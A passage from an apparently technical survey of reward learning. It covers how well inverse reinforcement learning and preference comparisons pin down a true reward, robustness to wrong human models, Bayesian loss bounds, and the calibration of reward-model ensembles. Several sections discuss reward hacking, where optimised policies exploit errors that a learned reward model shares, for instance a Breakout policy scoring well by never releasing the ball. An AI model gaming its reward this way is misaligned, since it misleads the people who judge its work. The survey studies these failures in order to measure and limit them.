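If the model is right, the true reward is somewhere in this set, but nothing in the data shows where. Suppose the two members furthest apart, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are a distance $w$ from each other, which is the width of the set. Whatever reward $\hat R$ the algorithm returns, the triangle inequality gives

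$$d(\hat R, R_1) + d(\hat R, R_2) \ge w.$$

At least one of these distances is $w/2$ or more, and either reward could be the true one, so any algorithm's worst-case error is at least $w/2$. For an algorithm that picks an arbitrary member, it can be $w$.

Suppose an expert always gives the first of the chatbot's three responses, and the engineer assumes that the expert acts optimally. Rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1.99 are consistent with this, and so are rewards of 1, −1.99 and 0.99. The angle between these two reward vectors is almost 120°. The safest guess is halfway between them, at 2, −1 and −1, but it could still be almost 60° off.

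More responses make the problem worse. With 101 responses, one compatible reward could give half of the other 100 almost the same score as the expert's choice and the rest very low scores, while another could swap the two halves. These rewards are about 169° apart, so any guess could be 84° off. With a bound that loose, Karwowski and colleagues' rule would stop training at almost any turn in the path.

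A chatbot that fully optimises either of these rewards still gives the expert's response, so the ambiguity does harm only if that response becomes unavailable or training stops partway.

### What different kinds of data reveal

A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals much more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

$$Q^\star(s,a) - Q^\star(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

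If the expert gives the three responses 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, both gaps between successive rewards are about 1. The rewards must then be 1, 0 and −1, up to an added constant.

When there are several steps, the formula shows how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. Write this difference as $A(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. A reward then explains the expert's policy exactly when its average over next states satisfies

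$$R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

for some function $V$ of the state. Any $V$ will do, and changing it is the same as potential shaping. The equation also fixes only the average over next states, so S′-redistribution remains possible. Neither change affects how a reward ranks policies, so the compatible set has a width of zero.

The same holds for an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

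With unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole runs from the same starting state, the algorithm learns the difference in return between any two possible runs. It still can't detect shaping, which shifts all of those returns equally. But each run includes the outcome of every action, so comparisons, unlike demonstrations, can distinguish a reward of 10 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a failed attempt from a reward of 8 for any attempt. The reward learned from comparisons therefore stays correct if the robot's brush wears out, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

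| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Largest angle between compatible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | How the actions that the expert avoids compare with each other | Up to almost 180° |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping and S′-redistribution | 0° |
| Entropy-regularised expert | Shaping and S′-redistribution | 0° |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs | Shaping and rewards for impossible moves | 0° |

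The zeros depend on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formulas assume. If someone who never makes mistakes chooses A over B and B over C, we learn how they rank the three, but not whether they prefer B to an even chance of A or C.

Data from a second environment can also narrow the set. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues did this by combining demonstrations from several environments. The owner's choice in the house where the robot's battery lasts for one kitchen or two hallways would distinguish values of 10 and 4 from values of 5 and 4.9.

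### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Now suppose the person follows a different model, $g$. The algorithm then converges to a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^\star)$, where $R^\star$ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call $f$ *ε-robust* to $g$ if $R_h$ is always within ε of $R^\star$ and three other conditions hold: the error is at most ε when $f$ is correct, $f$ can explain every policy that $g$ produces, and the two models differ.

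Skalse and Abate measure error with a STARC distance that equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, where θ is the projected angle. They describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to 60°, and a right angle corresponds to 0.71.

The error must be small even when $f$ is correct, so a model whose compatible sets are too wide cannot be robust to anything. This rules out the optimal-expert model for small ε in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. In the three-response example, the optimal-expert model is not robust for any ε below 0.87.

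Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann or entropy-regularised model is ε-robust if and only if the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of their own. For example, a person with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 might choose the second response as often as the model predicts for someone with rewards of 1, 0.2 and −1. The learned reward would then be off by about 7°. The condition covers every possible mistake in the model, but an engineer can't check it without knowing how the person really behaves.

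Assuming the wrong $\beta$ is a common but harmless mistake, because the learned reward is then the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, which ranks policies in the same way. A wrong weight on the entropy bonus is harmless for the same reason. Both mistakes are harmless only if the person is equally reliable everywhere. If the owner chooses more carefully in the kitchen than in the hallway, the algorithm will overstate the reward gaps in the kitchen relative to those in the hallway.

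Small errors in the observed policy can be much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to such errors exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property, and both noisy models are continuous. If three responses have true rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and $\beta$ is 1, the expert produces them 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of the time. Swapping the first and last percentages reverses the learned reward, and it would take about 40,000 observed choices to be 95% confident which of those two responses is better.

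An expert who hardly cares which response is better remains a problem even if rewards must have a minimum size, because a reward can be large purely because of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. The requirement would have to apply to the projected reward. Very strong preferences are also a problem, because the expert then almost never makes the mistakes that reveal the gaps.

### Slightly wrong discount factors and dynamics

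Published estimates of how quickly people discount future rewards vary widely, so an engineer is unlikely to know the exact discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if a behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor prevents it from being ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The result covers all three models above and holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

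Suppose a person can walk to work directly or through a park. The direct route earns a reward of 1, and the two steps of the detour earn nothing. The person's discount factor is 0.89, but the engineer assumes it is 0.9.

The engineer's algorithm could add 900 to the reward for entering the park and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At the assumed discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so the new reward fits the person's behaviour just as well. At the person's real discount factor of 0.89, they add 900 − 890 = 10 to the value of the detour, so a policy trained with that factor would walk through the park. Reversing the two changes fits the data equally well but lowers the detour's value by 10 at the real discount factor.

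With larger numbers in more complicated environments, the same construction produces two nearly opposite rewards. At least one of them is then about 90° or more from the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

The result for dynamics is similar. If a model ignores S′-redistribution, it is not robust to any error in the assumed transition probabilities for ε below 0.5, even if the error affects only one action in one state. For example, the engineer might believe that cleaning the kitchen succeeds 80% of the time, but the real rate is 79%. A reward of 1,000 for success and −3,960 for failure averages 8 at the assumed rate, the same as the flat reward of 8 for trying. At the real rate it averages −41.6, so the robot would avoid the kitchen.

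Larger errors in the dynamics can do damage without such extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where the action "right" is equally likely to move the agent right, up and right, or down and right. One reward could give 1 for any move to the right, while another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 for the action. If each reward gives the corresponding moves to the left the same values with the signs reversed, no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish the two. But on a grid where actions always work as intended, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

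These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 900 and −1,000 to explain a choice worth 1. If all rewards on the walk to work had to lie between −10 and 10, the wrong discount factor could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which is too little to change the route but could still reverse a preference worth 0.05. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed rewards in this way, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. A Bayesian prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely has a similar effect.

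Skalse and Abate also cite some less discouraging experimental evidence. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The theorems show that an engineer who knows only that the mistake is 1% cannot derive a useful bound on θ from it, but they don't show that a 1% mistake usually ruins a learned reward.

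### Why estimating the whole set takes so many demonstrations

With limited data, an engineer could try to estimate the whole compatible set, which would at least show how wide it is. For an optimal expert with policy $\pi_E$, researchers call it the *feasible set* and define it as

$$\{r : J_r(\pi_E) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi)\},$$

where $J_r$ is the return under reward $r$. When an algorithm can sample any state it likes, the number of samples it needs to estimate this set grows at most with the square of the number of states. That is manageable for a small grid but not for driving, where there are far too many states to visit.

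Reinforcement learning often handles large environments by assuming that they are linear, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features. An algorithm can then learn a few weights instead of a separate value for every state. But Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, even under this assumption, the number of demonstrations needed to estimate the feasible set still grows with the number of states, even if the expert never randomises.

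*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose there are a million situations, and in each an expert makes a single choice between two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so in every situation the first action has the same reward $w$, which is between −1 and 1, and the second has a reward of 0.

If the expert always takes the first action, $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in even one situation, the two actions must be equally good there, and since $w$ is the same in every situation, it must be 0. An algorithm that has seen only the first action in 999,999 situations therefore can't determine whether the feasible set is the whole range from 0 to 1 or just 0, because the expert might take the second action in the last situation.

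The linear structure restricts the rewards and the dynamics but not where the expert makes exceptions, so it doesn't help. The lower bound also holds for experts whose suboptimality lies in a known range, and for several broader classes of environment. However, if the algorithm has the expert's policy for every state, the number of practice runs it needs to learn the dynamics doesn't depend on the number of states.

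### Reward compatibility asks an easier question

In the example with a million equally likely situations, an expert who makes one exception loses only a millionth of the possible return when $w$ is 1. The feasible set treats this tiny loss as proof that $w$ cannot be 1. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure the size of the loss, which they call the reward's *(non)compatibility* with the expert:

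$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E).$$

A reward in the feasible set scores 0, and a higher score means the expert's behaviour makes less sense under that reward. The algorithm now takes one candidate reward and a threshold and reports whether the candidate's score is below the threshold, instead of returning a set.

This needs far less data because the score depends only on averages. In a linear environment, the expert's return under any candidate reward is a weighted sum of the average features along the demonstrations. An exception in one state out of a million hardly changes those averages. The team's algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the averages from the demonstrations, explores the environment separately to learn its dynamics, and then computes the best possible return under the candidate reward.

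For runs of $H$ steps, CATY-IRL estimates the scores of all candidate rewards to within ε with probability $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this takes

$$\frac{H^3 d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ demonstrations} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H^5 d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big) \ \text{ practice runs.}$$

Neither formula includes the number of states, but the results are still large. With ten steps, 20 features, δ = 5%, ε = 1 and returns that can range from −10 to 10, the formulas give about 60,000 demonstrations and 46 million practice runs if the omitted factors are 1. Lazzati and colleagues didn't test the algorithm experimentally. Their later paper extends the method to suboptimal experts and, in environments with few states, to fixed datasets with no further exploration.

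The cost of the easier question is clearest in an example from Lazzati and colleagues. An expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a soup that she hates, and always takes the muffin. The angles to her true reward follow from the values they give:

| Rewards for muffin, cake and soup | (Non)compatibility | Angle to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.99, −1 (true reward) | 0 | 0° |
| 0.99, 1, −1 | 0.01 | 0.5° |
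| 0.99, −1, 1 | 0.01 | 120° |
| −1, −1, 1 | 2 | almost 180° |

The second and third rewards have the same score, although the second is almost perfect and the third ranks the cake and the soup in the wrong order. A policy that fully optimises the third reward serves the soup, which is the worst possible outcome for the expert and has a normalised regret of 1. The feasible set would have excluded this reward. A low score therefore means that the expert would do nearly as well as possible under the candidate reward, but a policy trained on that reward can still do badly for the expert.

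The score also depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying the last reward in the table by 0.005 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01 without changing what it ranks highest, and a reward of zero everywhere always scores 0. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify the true reward any better than the feasible set can without other information, such as preferences. An engineer can use the score to reject rewards under which the expert's behavior is far from optimal, but not to obtain θ.

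### Comparisons when the state is hidden

Comparisons also depend on an assumed model of the environment if the algorithm can't see the full state. For example, a chatbot user who types "OK" may be satisfied or confused, and the right reward may depend on which. The algorithm has to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the conversation so far. Researchers call these probabilities a *belief*, and errors in the assumed dynamics make the belief wrong.

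Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove how much this affects the learned reward. They assume a linear reward with weights of length at most $B$ and features of length at most $L$, and Bradley–Terry choices between runs of $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon_b$ bounds the average belief error along a run, the error in the learned weights is at most of the order of

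$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\kappa\sqrt n} \;+\; \frac{T L\,\varepsilon_b}{\kappa\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; B\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

As in Zhu and colleagues' bound, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\kappa$ is the lowest slope of the logistic function. $\zeta$ keeps the bound valid in directions that the comparisons barely cover, and the proof sets it in proportion to $\varepsilon_b$. More comparisons directly reduce only the first term. The other two shrink with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires reducing that error to a quarter.

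The constants are again very pessimistic. For ten-step runs with rewards of at most 0.1 per step, the returns of two runs can differ by at most 2. If beliefs are off by one percentage point on average, the last two terms in the full version of the bound add up to about 3, which is more than this maximum difference, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing their sum to 0.3 would require beliefs accurate to 0.01 percentage points.

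Even so, the error here shrinks along with the error in the dynamics, whereas in Skalse and Abate's theorem any error in the dynamics could be disastrous. The two results are compatible because Zolnouri and Cayci limit the size of the weights, which rules out the huge compensating rewards in the earlier examples, and measure error only on the kind of runs that people compared.

They also need the environment to forget its past quickly, so that old belief errors fade. Let $p$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and $q$ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The theorem requires

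$$(1-p)(4-3q) < 1.$$

If $q$ is 0.5, $p$ must be above 0.6. A dirty kitchen in the robot's flat stays dirty until someone cleans it, so $p$ is 0 and the flat fails this condition. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. To calculate the bound, an engineer also needs to know how far the learned dynamics are from the true ones.

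## Uncertainty estimates produced by the learner itself

The bounds so far allow for the worst reward that fits the assumptions, even if it is improbable. A Bayesian learner instead computes how probable each reward is and estimates how much a policy would lose under the plausible ones. Large reward models use versions of the same idea that need less computation. These estimates can account for a shortage of data, but they are much less reliable when the learner's assumptions are wrong.

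### From sampled rewards to a bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each reward before the learner has seen any demonstrations $D$. Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*:

$$P(R\mid D) \propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R).$$

The factor $P(D\mid R)$ is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with reward $R$ would have made the demonstrated choices. The prior treats all rewards as equally likely. Brown and Niekum also fix the scale of the reward, because the size of the loss depends on it. They then bound the loss of a policy $\pi$ in four steps:

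1. Draw many rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$ from the posterior, using a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability.
2. For each $R_i$, find the best possible return and subtract the return of $\pi$. The result is the loss $Z_i$.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Take a high quantile, such as the value that 90% of the losses do not exceed.

Suppose the robot has seen its owner clean the kitchen before the hallway, and now has to work in the house where its battery lasts for one kitchen or two hallways. Let $h$ be the value of a hallway and $1-h$ the value of a kitchen. The two hallways together earn $1.9h$, so a robot that cleans the kitchen loses $2.9h - 1$ whenever that is positive. Ten sampled rewards might look like this:

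| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway value $h$ | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Loss from cleaning the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The average loss is only 0.09, but the 90% quantile is 0.28.

Ten samples are too few to rely on. There is a 35% chance that even the largest of ten losses is below the true 90% quantile. To be 95% confident of a bound on the $\alpha$ quantile, Brown and Niekum take the loss at position

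$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil$$

in the sorted list. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.9$, that is the 916th loss instead of the 900th. The formula treats the samples as independent, although successive steps of a random walk are not. The 95% also covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, and not the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

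The same samples could be used to estimate the angle θ in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If the robot has to commit to the kitchen, the hallways or the dock, nine of the ten sampled rewards are within about 39° of their average. If the posterior is right, an engineer could use 39° as a 90% bound on θ.

### Tests in small environments

Brown and Niekum tested their Bayesian bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, where the learner had to infer the values of eight kinds of terrain. After one demonstration, a bound on the 95% quantile exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. The excess fell to 0.25 after five demonstrations and 0.13 after nine, and the bound held in 98% of trials. An older theoretical bound exceeded the true loss by 143 after one demonstration. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight as the Bayesian bound was after one.

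They also ranked three driving policies after a single demonstration of driving without collisions. The Bayesian bounds on the loss were 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound, taken over every reward however implausible, ranked the safe policy last. That policy favored the right lane, whereas the demonstration switched lanes at random, and lane use affected the worst-case bound more than collisions did.

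In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) use the bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They divide the loss by the gap in return between the best policy and a policy that acts at random. The robot stops when a high quantile of this normalised loss falls below a threshold the user chooses.

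On 5 × 5 grids with four kinds of terrain, Trinh and colleagues computed bounds at confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Higher confidence levels gave looser bounds, but all three bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and almost always stayed above the true loss. By comparison, two older theoretical bounds required 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalised loss of 0.1.

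A simpler rule is to stop when the learned policy no longer changes. In the simulations, this rule was a much less accurate test of whether the policy was good enough, because several demonstrations in a row may convey the same information. Trinh and colleagues also asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot. With the Bayesian rule, the robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% to 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for two simpler rules. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

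In the simulations, the true reward was always a weighted sum of features given to the learner, and most of the simulated demonstrators acted optimally. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time, the bound depended heavily on the assumed reliability $\beta$. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Setting $\beta = 50$ overstated the demonstrator's reliability, and the bound was often below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that the robot rarely stopped too early when fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

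### Sampling rewards for Atari games

This method has to find the best policy for every sampled reward. In an Atari game, that would take more than ten hours of training per sample. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning from rankings of demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model then gives $P(D\mid R)$ without requiring an optimal policy.

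"Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences" first trains a network to reduce each game screen to 64 features. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights that turn these features into a reward. With 12 demonstrations, which give 66 pairs, drawing 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop. To evaluate a policy, the paper runs it to find its average features, then multiplies these by each set of sampled weights.

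In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Brown and colleagues compared policies from different stages of training on the real score, a policy that never releases the ball, and a policy trained on the most probable learned reward. They computed each policy's average return over the sampled rewards and its 5th percentile. They then added two ranked demonstrations and sampled again:

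| Policy | True score | Average return | 5th percentile | Average with two more demonstrations | 5th percentile with two more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest stage of training | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Latest stage of training | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |

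An engineer who looked only at the average would choose the policy that never releases the ball over the one from the latest stage of training. The 5th percentile reverses that choice. But the 5th percentile is even lower for the best policy in the table, which reached rows of bricks that nobody had hit in the demonstrations. A low percentile was therefore a sign of unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad. The 5th percentile also ranked the policy that never releases the ball slightly above the one from the earliest stage of training, even though the latter scored some points.

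The two extra demonstrations were a run of the policy that never releases the ball, ranked below all the others, and a run of the best policy, ranked above them. With these added, both measures ranked all four policies correctly. The estimate was therefore most useful for showing which behaviour a person should look at next.

The warning was clearer in Beam Rider, a shooting game. A policy that did nothing had a higher average return (102.5) than the best of the partly trained policies (57.6), but its 5th-percentile return was −1,557.

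### Confidence intervals for large reward models

If engineers freeze all but the last layer of a language reward model, the reward is again a weighted sum of features, and standard statistics gives an approximate confidence interval. In their survey, Liu and colleagues explain that, with enough comparisons, the fitted weights $\hat w$ are normally distributed around the true ones. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses. A 95% interval for the difference in reward is then

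$$\hat w\cdot z \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison $i$.

For the earlier example of twenty people who split 14 to 6, this gives 0.85 ± 0.96. The formula also applies to pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, another 100 compare B with C, and both groups split evenly. If each response has its own feature, the interval is ±0.39 for the compared pairs and ±0.55 for A and C.

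Valid intervals are harder to obtain from real data, because engineers often choose new comparisons based on earlier answers, and annotators differ from one another. Liu and colleagues regard valid intervals under these conditions as largely an open problem. Optimisation adds to the difficulty, because a 95% interval is meant for a pair chosen in advance. Among 1,000 such intervals, about 25 will lie entirely above the true value, and optimising a policy for the highest learned reward will tend to select those cases.

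*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that intervals can be right on average but unreliable for particular prompts. For example, 90% intervals could contain the true reward for all of 900 routine questions but none of 100 medical ones.

The *Laplace approximation* gives a Bayesian version of the same interval. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights. The curvature of the log-posterior at that point determines the distribution's width, so the calculation is the same except that the prior adds a term to $H$.

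### Ensembles and their calibration

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds, and sometimes on different resamples of the data. Its uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of the models' scores. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017, and ensembles became the most common approach for language models. To save computation, engineers often have the ensemble members share one language model and train only a small extra network (a *head*) or a small set of additional weights (a *LoRA adapter*) for each member. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses one model but randomly switches off parts of it each time it scores a response.

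The spread of scores across models can be misleading even when the models agree. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 6 and 5, both predict the same choices, but the standard deviation for each answer is 3.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero.

*RewardUQ* tested ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The main training set was about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and the test set was RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The researchers grouped predictions of similar probability and compared the average predicted probability in each group with the fraction of predictions that were correct. For models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 10 percentage points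 with all four methods.

The error of the upper and lower bounds was even smaller, at less than 0.01, but this measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every comparison would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore also rewards models for correct predictions where the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and penalises wrong ones.

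On this second score, the Laplace approximation did best in most settings but worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

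These tests measure agreement with labels on a fixed benchmark. The researchers did not train policies on the rewards, so the results don't show whether the estimates stay calibrated on an optimised policy's responses. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, and that using it to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

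### Errors that all the models share

If all models in an ensemble make the same mistake, they do not disagree about it. Suppose that each of $K$ models has an error made up of a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an independent part with variance $v^2$. Afrin and Shihab show that the average score then has an error variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{v^2}{K},$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

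$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,v^2.$$

The second formula does not include the shared part. If four models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, the disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of their average is 0.25. If 90% of the variance is shared, the disagreement falls to 0.075, which makes the ensemble look more certain, but it is much less accurate because the error variance of the average rises to 0.925.

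A better formula for disagreement between models would not detect an error they all share. If every model scores a response 1, the true reward could be 1, or it could be 0, with every model overrating the response by 1. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can tell such cases apart, so engineers need outside evidence or a further assumption.

They also estimated how much real models' errors overlap. If the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, then $K$ models reduce the error as much as

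$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. In their tests, four models were worth about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. However, Afrin and Shihab measured these errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all the others share. The true overlap may therefore be smaller.

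One response is to make the models more different. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared models that differed only in the random seed for finetuning with models that also had different pretraining seeds. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more diverse and generalised better. But for many kinds of reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores without doing what people want, the models' scores still agreed. New seeds do not change the human comparisons, so any annotator mistakes remain in the training data.

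Combining different reward models also helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The ensemble's average score picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the models did individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Penalising disagreement was not clearly better than averaging alone. The language model that wrote the answers was weak (only 3% of them were correct), so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

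A wrong model of the human can be even harder to detect, because more data make the learner more confident. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a rater prefers type A in 60% of comparisons but gives type B higher scores on average. After 2,000 comparisons, the learner's 95% interval for A's reward minus B's is 0.32 to 0.49. The models in an ensemble would all approach the same wrong answer, so their disagreement would shrink towards zero.

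The Bayesian bound can fail in the same way. Suppose the owner starts with the kitchen 20 times in a row and the learner assumes $\beta = 100$, the value that Brown and Niekum used for perfect demonstrators. Under this assumption, someone who valued the two rooms almost equally would start with the hallway nearly half the time. The posterior therefore gives such values almost no probability, and the 90% bound on the loss in the new house falls from 0.28 to zero. But an owner who never makes mistakes would start with the kitchen every time even if she valued the kitchen at 5 and the hallway at 4.9. On the scale of the earlier example, the robot's actual loss would then be 0.44.

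Treating $\beta$ as unknown would make the learner more cautious here. Trinh and colleagues suggest first estimating how reliable the demonstrator is, and Brown and Niekum cite a method that learns this from many demonstrations of varying quality. Both approaches address one possible mistake in the model of the demonstrator, a wrong value of $\beta$, but still assume that her errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

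The other option is outside evidence about the true reward. One judge is not enough to measure the shared error, because the judge's noise would be counted as part of it. Afrin and Shihab prove that two judges are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, because averaging the product of the two measured errors then cancels the judges' noise.

They tried this on the maths problems, using the correct answers as one judge and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, so the bound was uninformative. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended prompts, which have no correct answers, they compared two reward models from different families as possible judges. The rank correlation between the two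 models' scores was −0.21, so at least one was a poor substitute for the true reward.

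## Checking a learned reward against expert judgement

The most direct evidence about a learned reward comes from experts whose judgement the engineer trusts more than the original raters'. The engineer samples some cases, asks the experts to judge them, and measures how well the learned reward agrees with their answers. Karwowski and colleagues suggested estimating the angle θ for their stopping rule this way. A hundred judgements are enough for a rough estimate on typical cases, but they will usually miss the rare errors that an optimiser finds.

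### Scores, totals and choices

For a chatbot, experts can score several responses to each sampled prompt on a numerical scale. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so the engineer first subtracts each prompt's average from the expert scores and from the learned rewards. The correlation between the adjusted scores and rewards is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, with each response weighted by how often it appears in the sample. If the responses come from the system before training, this is the correlation $r$ in Liu, Sun and Zheng's guarantee. A practical sample can't estimate the projected angle, because that angle weights all possible responses equally and nearly all of them are gibberish.

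Scores for single steps are harder to use when behaviour unfolds over time, because two experts' scores may differ by potential shaping and correlate poorly even though they rank all policies alike. To avoid this, the engineer could ask experts how much better or worse each action is than what the robot would usually do in that situation. The VAL formula computes the same quantity, so the answers are already in a canonical form. But the question is hard to answer because the expert has to foresee the consequences of every action.

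Experts may find it easier to score a whole run. If all runs start in the same state, shaping has no effect on the correlation. But totals only reveal differences between the sampled runs. If the robot cleans both rooms in every run, the scores can show which order the owner prefers, but not whether she would give up a clean kitchen for two clean hallways.

Choosing between two options is easier still, and the choices may also be more stable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that if one language model replaces another as the judge, absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise choices.

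A choice shows which option has the higher reward but not by how much, so converting choices into an angle θ requires an assumption about how the rewards are distributed. If the learned and true rewards jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs on which they disagree is exactly θ/180°. Disagreement on 20% of pairs would then mean an angle of 36°. Without this assumption, perfect agreement doesn't guarantee a small angle. In the earlier best-of-N example, the learned reward ranked all three responses correctly, but the angle was still about 40°.

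### Sampling error and noisy scores

Suppose that experts score 100 responses and the correlation with the learned reward is 0.80, which corresponds to 37°. The standard 95% interval for a correlation is

$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big).$$

For $r = 0.80$ and $n = 100$ this gives 0.72 to 0.86, or an angle of 31° to 44°, so the safe value for the stopping rule is 44° rather than the point estimate of 37°. With 1,000 scores, the range would narrow to between 35° and 39°. The formula treats the scores as independent. If the learned reward tends to go wrong on particular prompts, the formula gives too narrow a range for scores from ten responses to each of ten prompts.

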